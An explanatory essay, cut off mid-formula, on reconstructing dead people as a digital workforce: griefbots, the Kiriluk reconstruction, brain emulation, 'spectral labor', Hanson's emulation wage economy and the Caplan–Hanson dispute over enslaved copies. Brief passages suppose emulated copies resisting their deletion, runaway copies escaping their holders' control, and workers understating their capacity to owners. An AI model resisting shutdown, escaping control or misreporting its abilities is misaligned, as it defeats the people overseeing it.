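# Dead people reconstructed and copied as a digital labor force

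## What it means to put a reconstructed dead person to work

A digital reconstruction of a dead person is software that answers, writes or speaks as that person would have. Most such systems so far have served mourners. *The Making of Digital Ghosts* (Spitale and Germani, 2025) cites an early example, the chatbot that Eugenia Kuyda made in 2016 from the text messages of a dead friend, Roman Mazurenko. Within a decade, a small industry was selling talking avatars of the dead, in China for as little as 20 yuan. Writers on the subject call these systems griefbots, deadbots or digital ghosts. In *Generative Ghosts* (2024), Morris and Brubaker introduced that term for AI agents that represent a dead person. An agent is a program that pursues a task over many steps instead of only replying, so it can also do some kinds of paid work. Whoever holds the files could run many copies of it at once, and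 the dead person can't be asked for permission.

One such worker already exists, on a very small scale. Igor Kiriluk, a Russian computational scientist, died suddenly in September 2022 and left a doctoral dissertation unfinished. In January 2026 an enthusiast for digital immortality set out to rebuild him. The builder's account, *Recreation of EA pioneer Igor Kiriluk*, lists as source material some 2,000 pages of private messages, 1,300 pages of scientific publications, and memories, recordings and photographs from Kiriluk's mother. The program restarts itself every half hour to decide what to do next. In its first 22 days it produced nine articles, two presentations and a seminar plan, according to an overview by Claude Code, the AI coding agent behind the system. It costs $110 to $120 a month to run, and the builder has to correct its errors by hand every day. It keeps returning to the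 dissertation, which the builder hopes it will finish.

### Brain emulation and reconstruction from traces

A dead person can be turned into a digital worker in two ways. An emulation is a software model of a particular brain, detailed enough to behave as that person would. A trace-based reconstruction is built from traces rather than from the brain. Traces are the records a person leaves, such as messages, documents, recordings and published work.

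Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, use the example of a language model trained on someone's diary to explain how imitating a person differs from emulating their brain. The model can learn the writer's style and opinions, but a diary holds far too little information to specify the writer's brain. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary omits, the model will most likely invent one. A true emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it was missing. This difference matters for work because an employer would want a dead engineer's judgment mostly for problems the engineer never wrote about, where a model trained on the engineer's writings has the least information.

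Emulation would be the better method, but no one can do it. Researchers would have to record the brain's activity, map its wiring, and fit a computer model to both. Recording requires a living brain, while mapping happens after death because it involves slicing the brain into sections tens of nanometers thick. If a person leaves only a preserved brain, researchers have its structure but no record of its activity, and Zanichelli and colleagues list inferring function from structure among the field's unsolved problems. The largest piece of human brain mapped at the level of single synapses was about one cubic millimeter, less than a millionth of the whole, and people had fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells.

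Since then, progress has come in insects. In *A connectomics milestone*, Januszewski and Jain (2026) announced the largest complete brain map to date, that of a male fruit fly, with about 166,000 neurons. The human brain has 86 billion, and they write that modeling it "remains out of reach." A map is also far from a working copy. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems showed a simulated fly that walked and groomed itself, and its chief executive seemed to confirm that the company had uploaded a fruit fly. The Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* objected that the walking and grooming were already programmed into the simulated body, and that the brain model only switched them on. The foundation, which promotes brain emulation and so had reason to welcome a success, also asked whether the model carried the memories of any individual fly, without which it would be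 a generic fly. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a five-year plan to collect data for a model of the human brain, but the model's feasibility is still in question.

Every human reconstruction now running is therefore trace-based. Kiriluk's case involves both routes, since his brain is in cold storage but the program that writes his articles does not use it.

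### Host model, persona, template and copy

The parts of a trace-based reconstruction are easy to confuse. The host model is the general language model that supplies most of the knowledge and skill. Kiriluk's reconstruction uses more than one. For a full reply, Anthropic's Claude makes a plan, Google's Gemini writes a draft and Claude edits it, while Gemini Flash, a faster model, writes short replies. The persona is the layer of instructions or training that makes a host model speak and judge like a particular person. In this case, it consists of an instruction to play Kiriluk and the material about him. The template is the stored files, accumulated memories and code, and a copy is one running instance of the template. If the builder started the same files on two machines, and set one to work on the dissertation and the other on the mail, there would be one template and two copies. Their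 memories would begin to differ once the second copy handled its first letter.

The distinction between persona and host comes from people who build these systems. *Sideloading* (Turchin and Sitelew, 2024) describes how to model a living person by giving a language model a book-length file of facts and letting the person correct the results. The persona is the modeled personality, and the host is the AI that computes it, which may know much more than the person did. Kiriluk's dissertation concerned Monte Carlo methods, a family of statistical techniques that rely on random sampling. Claude and Gemini know a good deal about these methods without any help from Kiriluk. If the system finishes the thesis, nobody will be able to tell from the text alone how much of the ability was his.

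Turchin and Sitelew also rely heavily on the subject's own corrections, which a dead subject can't provide. In Kiriluk's case, his friends had to judge the model instead. The closest of them reported that it conveyed his style, slang and interests with high accuracy. That friend wanted the project to succeed, and the report concerns Kiriluk's persona, so it doesn't establish whether the program can do what he could do.

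### What "the dead working" can mean

People who say that the dead are working may have quite different things in mind.

Putting a reconstructed dead person to work may mean reusing a recording. The person did the work while alive, and others still draw value from it. The University of Helsinki's *Dead labour*, an essay by a cyberpsychologist, takes its title from Karl Marx, who used the phrase for the machines, tools and infrastructure that earlier generations built and living workers still depend on. Recorded talk can be used in the same way. *Beloved Afterlives* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) recounts how James Vlahos interviewed his dying father for about twelve hours and then built a "Dadbot" that matched questions to stories, jokes and songs from those sessions. In its audit of the public pages of 93 services, which include pet memorials and general persona tools, 45 used only scripts or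 recordings of this sort.

Putting a reconstructed dead person to work may also mean getting new output from an imitation. Joshua Barbeau gave a service called Project December some old messages from his dead fiancée, and it composed sentences she had never written. Kiriluk's nine articles are also this kind of output. Such an imitation may have no experiences. A reader of the Kiriluk post argued that it almost certainly has none, because Balzac could describe a weeping character while drinking coffee, and a language model has probably learned an even easier way to produce the words. The builder largely agreed, and said that what the program reports about its feelings is no evidence of real ones. The design supports this view. According to Claude Code's overview, a weighted random draw selects the reconstruction's complaints about itching legs and blood sugar, and a rule keeps diabetes from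 coming up again for 25 messages.

In the strongest sense, putting a reconstructed dead person to work means that a revived person does the work, someone who has experiences and would feel the length of a long shift. Most people associate this with emulation, though even emulation might fail to achieve it. The same reader pointed out that engineers who compress an emulation to cut its running costs could remove whatever produced the experience and leave the words intact. An employer paying for the computing would have a motive to compress it this way.

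Much of the argument about exploitation goes wrong because people apply a complaint that fits one of these meanings to another. A complaint about money or permission can be valid even when only a recording is used, as when a company sells a dead singer's tapes and pays the heirs nothing. The same is true when living workers complain of losing their jobs. The University of Helsinki's *Mining the dead* describes labor unions contesting the use of AI to replace living workers with dead ones. The injured workers are alive, so their complaint doesn't depend on whether the replacements have an inner life.

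A complaint that a reconstruction misrepresents a dead person applies only when the software produces something new. Spitale and Germani observe that someone might be content for relatives to read their diary after the funeral, yet object to an AI that makes new statements from it in their name. If that is wrong, it wrongs the person who once lived, whether or not the software feels anything. Complaints about slavery, cruelty, overwork or wages owed to the worker apply only if the worker is a revived person, someone who can be enslaved or overworked. A critic of a griefbot company can therefore be right about consent but have no grounds to complain about the griefbot's working hours.

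### Spectral labor

The best-known academic term for the practice is spectral labor. Divon and Pentzold, media researchers in Jerusalem and Leipzig, introduced it in *Artificially alive*, published online in *New Media & Society* on 9 December 2025. They use it to mean that the dead become "involuntary sources of data, likeness, and affect" which others extract, circulate and turn into money. Affect here means emotional pull, such as a fan's devotion or a widow's longing.

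The qualitative study covers more than 50 cases (the abstract says 50) from the United States, Europe, the Middle East and East Asia, and sorts them into three modes by the purpose of the revival. Spectacularization is the restaging of famous figures as entertainment, such as a tour by an AI-generated Whitney Houston. Sociopoliticization is the return of victims of violence for a political or commemorative purpose; 404 Media's *Meta's AI Patent to Simulate Dead People* likens it to the case of a man killed in a road-rage incident whose AI likeness addressed the court. Mundanization is the everyday kind, in which people talk to a chatbot of a dead parent, partner or child. A collection like this can establish that each mode exists in several countries, but not how common any of them is or how much money anyone makes.

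In this account, the dead do very little that counts as work. Divon told 404 Media that they "work" through the extraction and reanimation of their data, likeness and affect. Steigman (2026), in *Artificially Alive*, a press release on the study, likewise describes the dead as "made to work" and explains this by the reuse of their photographs, voices and posts. The definition doesn't require the dead person to perform a task or to feel anything while others profit, so spectral labor is closer to mining the dead than to employing them. The term identifies a real grievance about permission and money, but it doesn't support a claim about wages or rest.

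The definition also requires a lack of consent, so it leaves out people like Michael Bommer, who recorded 300 phrases after a terminal diagnosis so that the company Eternos could build a talking version of him. The three modes mostly use the dead for who they were, such as a star, a victim or somebody's mother, whereas a labor force would use them for what they could do. *Dead labour* gives a closer example from the entrepreneur Hossein Rahnama, who in 2018 described building avatars of chief executives so that they could carry on as virtual consultants after death.

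Most of the revivals that Divon and Pentzold examined were one-off projects by families, museums, advocacy groups or startups. In early 2026, Divon was worried about scale, and specifically about a Meta patent for simulating a dead user's activity on its social networks. Meta said it had no plans to build the system. Divon argued that if a platform made this a standard feature, a user who had never objected might count as having agreed.

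### Where the question divides

A digital labor force of the dead would need several things to be true at once, and they can come apart.

Someone has to choose whom to reconstruct. If copying is cheap, an employer has little reason to reconstruct an average worker when the best one in the trade is available, so copies of a few very productive people might fill many jobs. Selection today works very differently. Kiriluk's builder started after a friend dreamed of the reconstruction, and went ahead because the mother agreed. The builder says that most parents refuse, and that they often control the documents.

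The economist Robin Hanson argues that copying would drive pay down toward the cost of running a copy. That cost is low, at $120 a month, but the daily repairs add to it because a living person does them.

Consent is often unclear even in existing services for dead humans. Of the 53 in Shi and DiFranzo's audit, 51 gave the public little or no clear information about who had authorized what, though some may have private procedures that the audit could not see. Kiriluk's builder relies on the mother's permission and on a guess that he would have said yes. A commenter on *Sideloading* rejected the idea of asking the reconstruction itself, because whoever runs the model can condition it, or regenerate its answer, until it agrees.

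Consent doesn't guarantee bargaining power, since a person can agree to terms they had no means of improving. A living worker can hold out for more or leave, but if a copy refuses a task, its owner can edit the persona and start another. So the person would probably have to bargain before death, or an advocate would have to do it for them. When synthetic videos of the dead singer Qiao Renliang spread in China in 2024, his father objected in public and asked for their removal. Of the same 53 services, 49 had no clear public route for an objection.

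Last, the person's ability has to survive reconstruction. Experiments can test this directly, but they have to separate what the person contributed from what the host model would have done anyway. If little of the dead person's skill survives, the employer is running a general AI model under that person's name and has no economic reason to copy that person rather than anyone else.

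## Robin Hanson's emulation economy and the fall of wages toward the cost of a copy

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University and a former AI researcher, has been asking since the early 1990s what would happen to the labor market if people could copy workers as easily as they copy software. He uses ordinary supply and demand to forecast a world full of emulations, but nobody can check the forecast against data because no human emulation exists. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016) quotes his fairly modest expectation that the analysis will usefully inform at least 30% of future situations if his key assumptions hold, and at least 10% overall.

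Hanson's argument about wages depends on workers being cheap to copy, not on their being alive. It also helps us work out who would end up with the money.

### The contract lawyer who agrees to a copy

In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), Hanson imagines a contract lawyer who is already an emulation and is offered payment for a copy of her to be made. She doesn't care whether more people like her exist. She would keep her job, her spouse and any unique possessions, such as a painting, and the copy would start with none of these.

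A contract lawyer might agree to be copied if she thinks the copy would find its life worth living. The copy can also work as a contract lawyer, so it meets her condition if its wages, plus interest on any savings it starts with, cover some minimum standard of living. If lawyers earn well above that minimum, she can agree even when the copy starts out in debt. A lender pays for the hardware, and the copy repays the loan from its wages, with enough left over that it prefers existing to not existing. She doesn't have to be rich to be copied many times, because lenders will pay for the copies as long as they expect to be repaid.

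Hanson then allows that the lawyer may like the company of her copies and dislike the competition. He combines both feelings into one number, the lowest expected income at which she would still make another copy. She keeps copying herself while lawyers earn more than that, and each new lawyer lowers the wage a little. She stops when the wage reaches her number, but any lawyer with a lower number continues. The wage ends up near the lowest income that any of these lawyers will accept.

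A few people willing to be copied are therefore enough to push wages down toward the cost of a copy. In an ordinary labor market, someone who will work for very little can fill only one job, so other workers can ignore them. But if 999 out of 1,000 emulated lawyers refuse to make copies, the thousandth can still make enough to fill every vacancy in the profession. Hanson conceded that most emulations might reject his lawyer's reasoning. In a footnote, he explained that by "a few" he meant too many to conspire to keep their wages high.

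The profession would then have more lawyers than before, but many of the former lawyers would be out of work, and a large fraction of those practicing would be copies of the same woman. Hanson thought contract law would suit this arrangement because a large number of standardized workers can build a reputation together, while a trade that values creativity would suffer if all its workers had the same mind. Investors could also fund copies to learn a trade she had never practiced, if it paid more than her minimum plus the cost of learning it.

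Hanson argued that falling wages would select for people willing to live at bare subsistence, though few people today would accept it. Those who insist on a comfortable income would stop making copies early, leaving people who value even a hard life to continue. Lenders would speed this up by looking for "the few capable people with the most extreme and pliable values," who would be the best credit risks.

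Total wealth would still rise, because the extra lawyers all produce something, but each worker's pay would fall. In the standard formula that Epoch AI uses, the wage is proportional to L^(a−1), where L is the amount of labor and a is a number between 0 and 1. If a is 0.6, ten times as much labor cuts the wage by about 60%, unless capital or technology grows enough to compensate. Owners of shares and real estate would do well, and in 1994 Hanson advised his readers to shift their wealth from their own earning power to such assets.

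### The wage rule and an example

While writing his book on the subject, Hanson gave a more compact version to Gizmodo's science site. In io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?* he says that once factories can make the necessary computers quickly, the wage for each type of job must fall to the sum of three costs. In symbols:

w = c + T/N + m

Here w is the hourly wage, and c is the hourly cost of renting and running the hardware for one copy. T is the cost of training an emulation for the job, expressed per hour of a copy's working life, and N is the number of trained copies that share this cost. The extra payoff needed to get two productive emulations to compete for that type of job is m.

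Suppose, purely for illustration, that hardware costs $2 an hour, training costs $500,000, and each copy works for 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work. Suppose also that m is zero, so emulations will compete for work that pays no more than their costs. If there is only one copy, training adds $250 to the cost of each hour.

| Trained copies (N) | Training cost per hour | Hourly wage |
|---|---|---|
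| 1 | $250 | $252 |
| 100 | $2.50 | $4.50 |
| 10,000 | $0.025 | about $2.03 |

Nearly all of the fall in wages happens within the first 10,000 copies. With 125 copies, training already costs no more per hour than the hardware, and going from 10,000 copies to a million saves less than three cents an hour. An expensive education therefore adds almost nothing to the wage of someone an employer can copy 10,000 times.

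The term m accounts for the lawyer's reluctance to live badly. If the least demanding emulations each want $3 an hour on top of their costs, the wage for 10,000 copies is $5.03. Hanson's rule requires two competitors because a sole supplier could stop making copies when the wage got too low for her. In the 1994 version, one willing lawyer could bring the wage down alone because each of her copies was free to make more copies, so in effect she was competing with herself.

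Hanson's theory supports a fall in wages much better than it supports any particular wage, and he has given different answers about how close wages would get to the cost of hardware. In the chapter summaries of *The Age of Em* (2016), he puts almost all wages within roughly a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities by the time people have scanned 1,000 competing humans and found 1,000 useful tweaks to their minds. Bayesian Investor's *The Age of Em* (2016), a review, asked whether he meant 50% above subsistence or 1%, and a reply beneath it, apparently from Hanson, guessed that 10% would be typical. If hardware costs $2 an hour, these answers run from $2.20 to $8 an hour, which would leave a copy between 20 cents and $6 an hour after it paid to keep running.

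Living on a subsistence wage would feel different from human poverty. Hanson expects emulations to live mostly in virtual reality, where they need not experience hunger, grime or physical pain, and where a beautiful apartment costs little compared with running the mind that lives in it. They would mainly be short of free time.

### Who becomes a template

In a 2012 talk, *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, Hanson says that profit-seeking firms would scan the smartest, most conscientious and most adaptable people, and that most emulations might descend from about 300 humans. In 1994 he had written of the first few dozen. By 2016 he was saying that most wages would go to the 1,000 most productive clans, where a clan is all the copies of one original person. These numbers are guesses, but all are tiny compared with the billions of people a firm could choose from.

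Hanson's Overcoming Bias post *Boost For Being Best* estimates how much more productive the best person at a task is than other people. If an ability follows a normal distribution, the best of 10 billion people will on average be about 6.4 standard deviations above the mean. Using the spread of wages today as a guide to productivity, Hanson estimated that the best person in the world at a task is four to five times as productive as the median person, but only a little over 3% more productive than the second best and 5% more than the third.

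Such extraordinary workers are paid well today because there are so few of them. A hospital that wants a brilliant surgeon must outbid other hospitals for her hours, but it would not need to if anyone could rent another copy of her. In a passage from the book that the economist Bryan Caplan quoted on Econlib, Hanson says that the most skilled emulations can be as plentiful as any other kind, so employers would stop paying extra for workers who are smarter, healthier or prettier. Wages would still reflect differences in training costs. He adds that employers who now hire few lawyers because lawyers are expensive would hire more of them, and fewer janitors. In the example above, a copied lawyer and a copied janitor use the same $2 of hardware, so an employer might as well choose the lawyer for any work where she is useful.

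### Living templates, dead templates and cryonics patients

Hanson's accounts differ on whether the first templates would be living or dead people. In the book's summary, he expects the first scans to destroy the brain and to be of people at the peak of their careers, with younger people scanned later. This describes living professionals who consent to give up their bodies to become templates. Their copies would go to work after the originals have died.

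In a footnote to the 1994 paper, however, Hanson wrote that many of the first emulations might well be cryonics patients, people who had arranged to have their bodies or brains preserved at very low temperature after death. Legal permission to dissect and experiment on their brains might be easier to get, he reasoned. The passage with this footnote argues that early emulations would have more experience and lower costs, and that employers would already know they worked, so billions of copies of the first few dozen might fill almost all the jobs in the economy. If many of those few dozen were cryonics patients, the labor force could consist largely of copies of dead people.

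Hanson seems to have kept this view after the book came out. A profile in *The Age of EM*, a 2017 issue of Cryonics magazine mostly about his work, reports his prediction that consenting cryonics patients are a likely source of the first emulations. He has been a member of Alcor, the cryonics organization that publishes the magazine, since 1995. In a scenario the economist James Miller imagines in the same issue, engineers must slice the brain, so they can't use living people, and nearly everyone about to die refuses to take part. Many Alcor members had agreed beforehand, so most of the usable brains are those of cryonics patients, and Alcor stores the best-preserved ones.

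The pool of cryonics patients is very small. Alcor had 151 in May 2017. If they were a random sample of humanity, which they are not, the best of them at a given task would be about 2.6 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 6.4 for the best of 10 billion people. Most also did not die at the peak of their careers. They could dominate the labor market only if a head start mattered more than talent, and Hanson's case for selecting the most productive people on Earth counts against that once living volunteers come forward. Emulating a preserved brain would also require working out what its neurons did from their structure alone, which is an unsolved problem.

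Both versions depend on consent. Hanson's 1994 paper suggests that cryonics patients may want to give explicit permission to become emulations, and the patients in the magazine's account consent. Neither version predicts what would happen to people who left no instructions.

### Copies that last a day

Hanson expects most emulated workers to be very short-lived, because a copy that rests between shifts still takes up hardware. If hardware costs $2 an hour to run, a copy that works for eight hours and rests for 16 costs $6 per hour of work. A copy that works for eight hours and then ends costs $2. In the book, Hanson calls these short-lived copies spurs, expects many of their tasks to take about an hour, and puts the saving at a factor of two or three. Employers would lose whatever a spur learned on the job, so spurs suit work in which one day's experience adds little to the next.

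Slate Star Codex gives the example of a surgeon who performs five operations a day and doesn't need to remember any of them the next morning. The employer lets one emulation sleep a full night and saves it in that rested state. A copy operates until it gets tired, then the employer deletes it and starts another from the same saved state, so no copy ever has to sleep.

In his 2012 talk, Hanson described a plumber who remembers a life of leisure. Every morning his employer makes a thousand copies of him, and each works a two-hour plumbing job. Then all but one of them end, and the survivor takes the rest of the day off. He remembers working two hours a day, and so will all of tomorrow's copies. But together the copies ran for about 2,022 hours that day and spent 2,000 of them on plumbing, so his honest account of his working conditions would be very misleading.

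Hanson compares the end of a spur to forgetting what happened at a party, since the original goes on and loses only a few hours. Slate Star Codex points out that it hardly matters whether he is right philosophically, because some people will feel this way and they are the ones who will volunteer. Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World* is less sure that spurs would accept their end, and expects serious conflict because each would be a fully aware person. It also notes that rebels would have little scope to resist, because their originators would give them only enough computing time for the task.

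### Who can still earn a surplus

Even in this economy, whoever can limit the number of copies can earn more than the cost of running one. Hanson made this point in 1994, comparing trained emulations to software, which companies sell for much more than the cost of making another copy because they have to recover the cost of writing it. He suggested that some families of copies might control prices by deciding centrally how many copies to make, instead of leaving each copy free to make more.

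The surplus may be small even then. In his blog post, Hanson reasons that under the strongest competition, the best clan can charge extra only for how much more productive it is than the second-best. If the second-best lawyer costs $2 an hour and the best gets 3% more done, an employer will pay up to $2.06 for the best. Hanson calculates that this amounts to an extra 20 minutes of leisure a day. He thinks the true figure would be higher, partly because real abilities probably have more extreme outliers than a normal distribution does. If incomes at the top were as unequal as the largest fortunes are now, it would be about an hour.

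A clan must also stop its own members from undercutting one another. On Overcoming Bias, Hanson explained that a clan would pay for its members' training and marketing in return for a share of their wages. A copy bound by such a contract couldn't accept a job at exactly subsistence pay, because it would have nothing left to give the clan. One reader objected that some copy will always take the lower wage when the alternative is deletion, and that one defector is enough to destroy the clan's margin. Hanson replied that clans without such contracts would go bankrupt and disappear.

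His reply explains why clans would want enforceable contracts, but not how they would enforce them. The clan of 100 in the table must charge $4.50 an hour to recover its spending on training. A runaway copy already has the training and owes nothing for it, so it can profit at $2.01 an hour. It can also make more copies of itself with the same advantage. The runaways would remain even if the original clan went bankrupt. The surplus therefore depends on physical and legal control of the files, which is one reason Hanson expects emulations to be obsessed with theft. In the 2012 talk he mentions another threat to the surplus. Some people might offer themselves as "open source," free for anyone to copy and run, and every other worker could then charge only for being better than them.

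A dead person reconstructed without permission is in a much weaker bargaining position than the lawyer. She could refuse to be copied, hold out for her minimum income, or join her copies in limiting their numbers. The reconstructed person can do none of this, because whoever holds the template decides how many copies to run and keeps any surplus.

The holder also doesn't have to pay for the education, which the dead person, their parents or the state paid for decades ago, so T covers only the cost of reconstruction. This makes it easier to undercut living workers who are still paying off their own training. Igor Kiriluk's reconstruction costs $120 a month to run, which puts c at about 16 cents an hour, excluding the builder's repairs.

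Even the holder's control may be weak when a reconstruction is built from traces. An emulation would come from one brain, which somebody can lock up, but traces usually exist in several places. Anyone can collect Kiriluk's scientific publications and build a rival version, though his private messages and his mother's recollections are harder to get. If the public traces are enough for the job, competition among builders will push the price down to roughly the cost of running the software, leaving no surplus for an heir or estate to claim.

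### What has to hold for wages to fall

In his forecast, Hanson assumes that the law allows copying, that enough capable people are willing to become templates, that they don't form a cartel, and that AI built from scratch is still much worse than a human at many jobs.

Hanson assumes light regulation mainly because it simplifies the analysis, and he accepts that governments could interfere. He told io9 that minimum-wage laws could force wages up. But places with such laws would be at a disadvantage to places without them, and the further the legal minimum rose above the market wage, the more businesspeople would be tempted to run hidden copies of themselves. If the minimum were $15 an hour and a copy cost about $2 an hour, an employer would save roughly $13 for each hour of hidden work. Hanson thinks enforcement might have to be draconian. He may be underrating partial measures. A country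 could require anyone who sells legal services to its residents to declare the copies they use, which might protect many local jobs even if every exporter moved abroad.

In the book's summary, Hanson grants that strong global coordination could prevent the fall in wages by limiting the number of copies, but says this would need strong surveillance, which is hard to manage. He had argued in 1994 that without a world government or strong international agreements, a ban would only delay the transition until some country defied it, and that the delay would make the transition more sudden and more unequal. He preferred to tax emulations and copies and give the proceeds to the people who lose out, though he noted that this would take money from poor copies and give it to comparatively rich humans. The effect of a copy limit would also depend on who holds the permits. If the template's owner holds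 them, the higher wage goes to the owner, and the copy is no better off.

The assumption that willing templates can be found looks fairly safe in the long run, because copies of one person can staff a whole trade. It is weaker at the beginning, when scanning still kills the patient and the few volunteers may not be very good at the jobs employers want to fill. Those early templates could hold out for decent terms.

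The concentration that Hanson predicts ought to make it easier for clans to form a cartel, since two or three clans can reach an agreement that a million separate lawyers couldn't. He admits that the best few could probably coordinate to some extent, but by his figures they wouldn't gain much. If the two best clans agree on wages but still compete with the third, the best gets 30 extra minutes of leisure a day instead of 20, and the second gets 10 instead of none. Clans just below the cartel are nearly as good and would take its customers if it asked for much more. To bring wages back to anything like today's levels, a cartel would have to include almost every competent clan and keep out the open-source copies. That seems plausible only while there are very few templates, or if a government helps.

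In Cryonics magazine, the novelist David Brin raises a broader doubt about competition. He points out that for most of history the powerful have tried, often successfully, to become monopolists or kings, and that competitive markets survive only where regulation keeps power divided. Some clans of emulations would surely try the same thing. If they succeeded, wages would depend on what the rulers allowed, and copies might earn less or more than Hanson predicts.

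In a chapter of *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom discusses "multipolar" outcomes, in which many agents compete after advanced AI arrives. The alternative is a "singleton," a single authority that makes the highest-level decisions. Bostrom compares human workers to horses, which became more valuable when people invented better carriages and plows, then far less valuable once cars and tractors replaced them. He largely agrees with Hanson that digital workers can reproduce so fast that their numbers may grow until wages fall to subsistence. But he is much more worried about the result, because competition could favor minds that work well and enjoy nothing, or even minds that have no experiences at all. A singleton could prevent this by controlling reproduction, but a world with one unchallenged ruler has its own dangers.

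The assumption about AI has held up worst. Hanson used to ask AI researchers how far their subfields had come toward human ability in 20 years. They typically answered 5% to 10% of the way, from which he projected another two to four centuries of work. General AI models now write Kiriluk's articles, while human emulation is still out of reach. On the podcast The Jim Rutt Show, Hanson argued that emulations don't have to be better at everything, and that his scenario would still play out in the jobs they do best, as long as those jobs make up a substantial share of the work. If there are no such jobs, the wage rule still applies to copyable software in general, which can be made without scanning anyone's brain.

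Hanson also leaves open who would own the copies. He told io9 that economists can use supply and demand to predict the price of an emulation's labor without settling whether the emulation is a slave or a free citizen. He expected slavery to bring little profit when wages are so close to subsistence.

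## The Caplan–Hanson dispute over whether copied workers would be enslaved

Bryan Caplan, Hanson's fellow economist at George Mason University, thinks owners would enslave most emulations. He argued this on Econlib in June and July 2016, soon after *The Age of Em* came out, and Hanson answered on his blog, Overcoming Bias. Both based their forecasts on evidence from human slaves and employees.

Caplan did not intend his forecast of slavery as a warning, because he doubts that a simulation would be conscious, and if it isn't, the slavery would hurt nobody. He wrote that emulations would feel no more pain than paper in a shredder and that biological humans would be fabulously rich. Someone who thinks emulations can suffer might accept the same forecast and find it horrifying.

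### Caplan's argument

In his June review of the book, Caplan asked why firms wouldn't mostly copy the most "robot-like" people, "humble workaholics with minimal personal life," and drive the copies with threats of hunger, pain and death. Hanson's book had pointed out that modern employers almost never use pain, which suggests it doesn't work well. Caplan replied that employers avoid it because free workers would quit. Stalin's nuclear scientists couldn't quit, and fear of execution was a powerful motivator for them.

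In July, Caplan argued step by step that a large majority of emulations would effectively be slaves "with little human personality," a slightly weaker conclusion than Hanson had attributed to him.

Caplan thinks empathy evolved mainly to help humans cooperate with each other. We feel a little of it for large mammals and hardly any for machines. He therefore expects that most people wouldn't regard an emulation as human, and that the law wouldn't treat it as human either. Later that month, replying to Hanson's summary of his views, Caplan (2016) said he expected people to treat emulations worse than animals, more like characters in a video game.

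The people who make the first emulations also decide which brains to copy and where the copies wake up. If neither conscience nor law stops them, they will follow their own interests and could enslave the copies.

Caplan then argues that an owner has only one selfish reason to treat a worker as anything other than a slave, which is that the owner doesn't know what the worker can do. Suppose a slave can make ten good chairs a week but makes six and says that six is the limit. An owner who can't tell whether this is true may do better by letting the slave keep some of the money from every chair after the sixth. Caplan thinks this is why artisan slaves were treated better than field slaves.

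Copying would let the owner find out how much the chairmaker can produce. The owner makes a few dozen copies of the chairmaker, threatens them with death if they do badly, and records what they achieve. Every other copy has the same abilities, so the owner can demand ten chairs from each and punish any copy that makes nine.

The owner can also choose a docile person to copy. Docile slaves are more profitable because nobody has to spend money frightening them. American slaveholders sent rebellious slaves to "breakers," and Caplan regards emulation as a quicker way to get the same result. He expects the slavery to last, because the cost of treating emulations well would grow with their numbers, and workers selected for docility are unlikely to organize a revolt.

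The trial copies work only when the job stays the same. A test can establish how many chairs someone can make, but it is much less useful for a manager whose problems next year will differ from this year's. Peter McCluskey, commenting under the July post, added that emulations may run far faster than their owners. An owner who checks on them once a day might leave them alone for what they experience as three or four years, about as long as the longest sea voyages of past centuries. The owner could appoint fast emulations as overseers, but McCluskey expected emulated managers to feel empathy for emulated employees, as human managers do for human ones.

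### Hanson's replies

Hanson wrote in *Caplan on Age of Em* that he had never ruled out slavery, but saw no good reason to expect it for most emulations. Slaves under Stalin and the Nazis weren't known for their productivity, and research on motivation suggests that threats of pain help mainly with routine physical work. He considered the few hundred most productive people alive today the best guide to emulations, and said nobody thinks torture would make those people more productive in the long run.

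Hanson read the literature on slavery after Caplan told him to. In *The Future of Slavery*, he treats owning a person as owning several separate rights, over the person's pain, actions and income. An owner can enforce all of these rights strictly, as with a galley rower or a cotton picker. Owners often allowed domestic slaves and slaves with complex jobs some discretion and earnings. An owner can also sell the rights back to the worker for a ransom, or turn the whole claim into a debt, so that the worker chooses a job and a home but has to make payments.

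Hanson argues that tight control is profitable when an overseer can easily see whether the work is being done. If the job requires judgment or initiative, the owner earns more by loosening control. Hanson expects most emulations to have complex jobs, for which full control would be inefficient. A debt contract would give investors nearly everything they could get from slavery, without damaging the workers' motivation.

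Some of Hanson's historical claims are questionable. In *Robin Hanson on Slavery* (2016), Bradley Hansen objected that several of them were wrong or open to dispute, beginning with the claim that slaves were usually a minority, about 10% of the population in the Roman Empire and the US South. The 1860 census found that about a third of the people in the slaveholding states were enslaved. When the law protected slavery and the crop suited it, slavery was a much larger part of the economy than Hanson's figure implies.

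Hanson was even less convinced by the claim about docility. He could find no data on what slave buyers paid for it. Personality researchers group docility with passivity, which correlates most strongly with neuroticism, and neurotic people tend to be less productive. Hanson had also challenged Caplan to check five random pages of *The Age of Em*, and Caplan judged them 80% wrong. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Hanson recounted the results as 63% wrong and calculated that the figure would fall to 31% if Caplan stopped assuming that emulations would be like robots.

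Hanson later restated this objection in *My Caplan Turing Test*, reasoning that owners would make docility a top priority only if rebellions were frequent and expensive. A slave-owning firm would therefore have to either pay for rebellions or accept docile but less creative workers, and a firm with free workers would have an advantage in both cases.

Hanson's objection is weaker than it looks, because by his own estimate the best person at a task is only about 5% more productive than the third best. If the best lawyer is defiant and the third best is obedient, an owner who chooses the obedient one loses about 5% of output. Even if docile people are generally worse lawyers, the owner needs only one good one to copy and has billions of people to search. The objection still applies to jobs in which obedience itself makes the work worse, such as telling a client that the plan is foolish.

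Hanson's best reply concerns the successful professionals whose brains he expects the first scans to destroy. In *Caplan Debate Status*, he points out that either these people see emulations as human and expect decent treatment, or somebody has to kill them against their will. The owners in Caplan's scenario therefore can't simply scan whomever they like.

This argument applies only to the early period, because Hanson concedes that attitudes toward slavery might change later. He also grants that if the law allows slavery, one productive slave could be copied enough times to fill an entire sector.

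### What an owner gains at subsistence

Hanson bases his claim that slavery pays badly when wages are near subsistence partly on history. He told Gizmodo that high wages attracted slavers in the past. Caplan mainly argued that a worker's credible threat to quit has a huge effect on how the money is divided. But if free workers earn almost nothing above their running costs, an owner would have little to gain by enslaving them.

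A formula makes the disagreement easier to see. An owner who replaces a free copy with a slave gains, per hour,

(1 − d)w − c − s

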